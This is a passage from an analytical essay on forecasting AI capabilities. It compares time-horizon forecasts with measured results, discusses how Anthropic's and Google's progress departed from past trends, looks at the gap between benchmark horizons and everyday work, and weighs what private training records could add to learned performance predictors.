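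Cotra's forecasts are the most informative because she gave a range and then revised it. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 was measured, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and well below the March revision. The comparison is not entirely fair to the revision, because Cotra was guessing at the horizon on tasks like METR's older ones, and she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it. The newer set is harder, and a few weeks of the year remain. But the revision rested largely on one measurement, whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon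 would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. When a finished model's capability is this uncertain, it is hard to tell whether a forecast of it was accurate.

People chose these few cases because they found them worth discussing, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for trend forecasts. Some of the forecasts were too high and others too low, so a forecaster can't fix the errors by always guessing higher.

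### When a developer leaves the trend

Forecasts based on past trends fail when the pace of progress changes at one company. Epoch's capability index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can track models that didn't all take the same tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, so extending Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed. METR's interval for the overall speedup is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

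The evidence for the cause is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about it. So inside information narrows the possibilities without making the future pace of progress obvious.

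Google explains its own progress differently. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though it had automated some parts. Gemini 4 Argon still scored above the trend of Google's internal capability index. Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt, a news site that covered the report in October 2026. Neither company's reported explanation depends on a new architecture, so an architecture encoding would probably have missed both departures. An encoding that also included training compute might have captured part of Google's departure.

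Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash line, scores 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Argon, released only about seven months later, scores 53. Someone who assumed that Google would catch up with OpenAI would have been exactly right without knowing anything about Argon's design. This is a single case, but any predictor for closed models has to beat the baseline set by simple guesses of this kind.

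### Benchmarks and everyday work

Any of these forecasts could be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about the model's value at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. He used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. (The choice of standard matters a great deal. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80%, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.)

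Converting Epoch's index into a time horizon gave 26.7 hours for the frontier on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models.

Naam concludes that the influential charts are badly misleading about real work, but the evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting one index to another. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, which would lower the measured horizon for a person too, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the comparison is a good reason to ask which tasks a forecast covers. A predictor trained on METR's results would forecast those results, and it could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more if used to estimate the work a model can do unsupervised in an office.

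### What private training records could add

The strongest argument for learned predictors is that nobody outside the large companies has had the right data to train them. Zhang and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because public logs are limited. Even for AdamW, the most familiar optimizer, several settings hardly varied in the logs, so NCPL couldn't reliably learn their effects. They point out that with more logs, such a predictor could learn from far more runs than any human researcher could study.

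A frontier developer probably has full records of the architecture, data and code for many thousands of runs. When Epoch AI compared companies' research compute with their final training runs, it assumed that firms spend a model's research compute several months before releasing it. Much of the relevant evidence should therefore exist before outsiders see the model.

Private records would fix several problems. They include failed and unstable runs, which Zhang and colleagues had to remove and companies seldom publish, and designs that turned out badly, which are missing from regressions on released models. They also include close relatives of the planned model. This may be the largest advantage, given how much NCPL's skill depended on having such relatives in its training data when Zhao and colleagues retrained it.

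The extrapolation distance also shrinks. If a developer's records include its last frontier model and the next one uses five times as much compute, the predictor has to extrapolate by 0.7 orders of magnitude. That is less than the one order of magnitude over which NCPL has already worked, and far less than the 5.6 between its largest test run and Grok 4.

There are good reasons not to expect too much from this. A company might have thousands of small runs but only a handful near its largest scale, and each of those probably differs from the one before in architecture, data and post-training together. With so few examples, a predictor can't separate the effects of those changes. A new kind of layer would have no examples at that scale. The records would also help most with predicting loss, while predicting capability from loss would require results from post-trained models, which are rarer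 than pretraining runs even inside a company.

OpenAI and Meta based their published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 on fitted curves that start from compute, and neither company described a predictor trained on configurations. This is weak evidence about what they do privately, particularly several years later. Rivals could use a good predictor to decide which experiments to skip, so its details would be the kind of information that Anthropic had METR redact.
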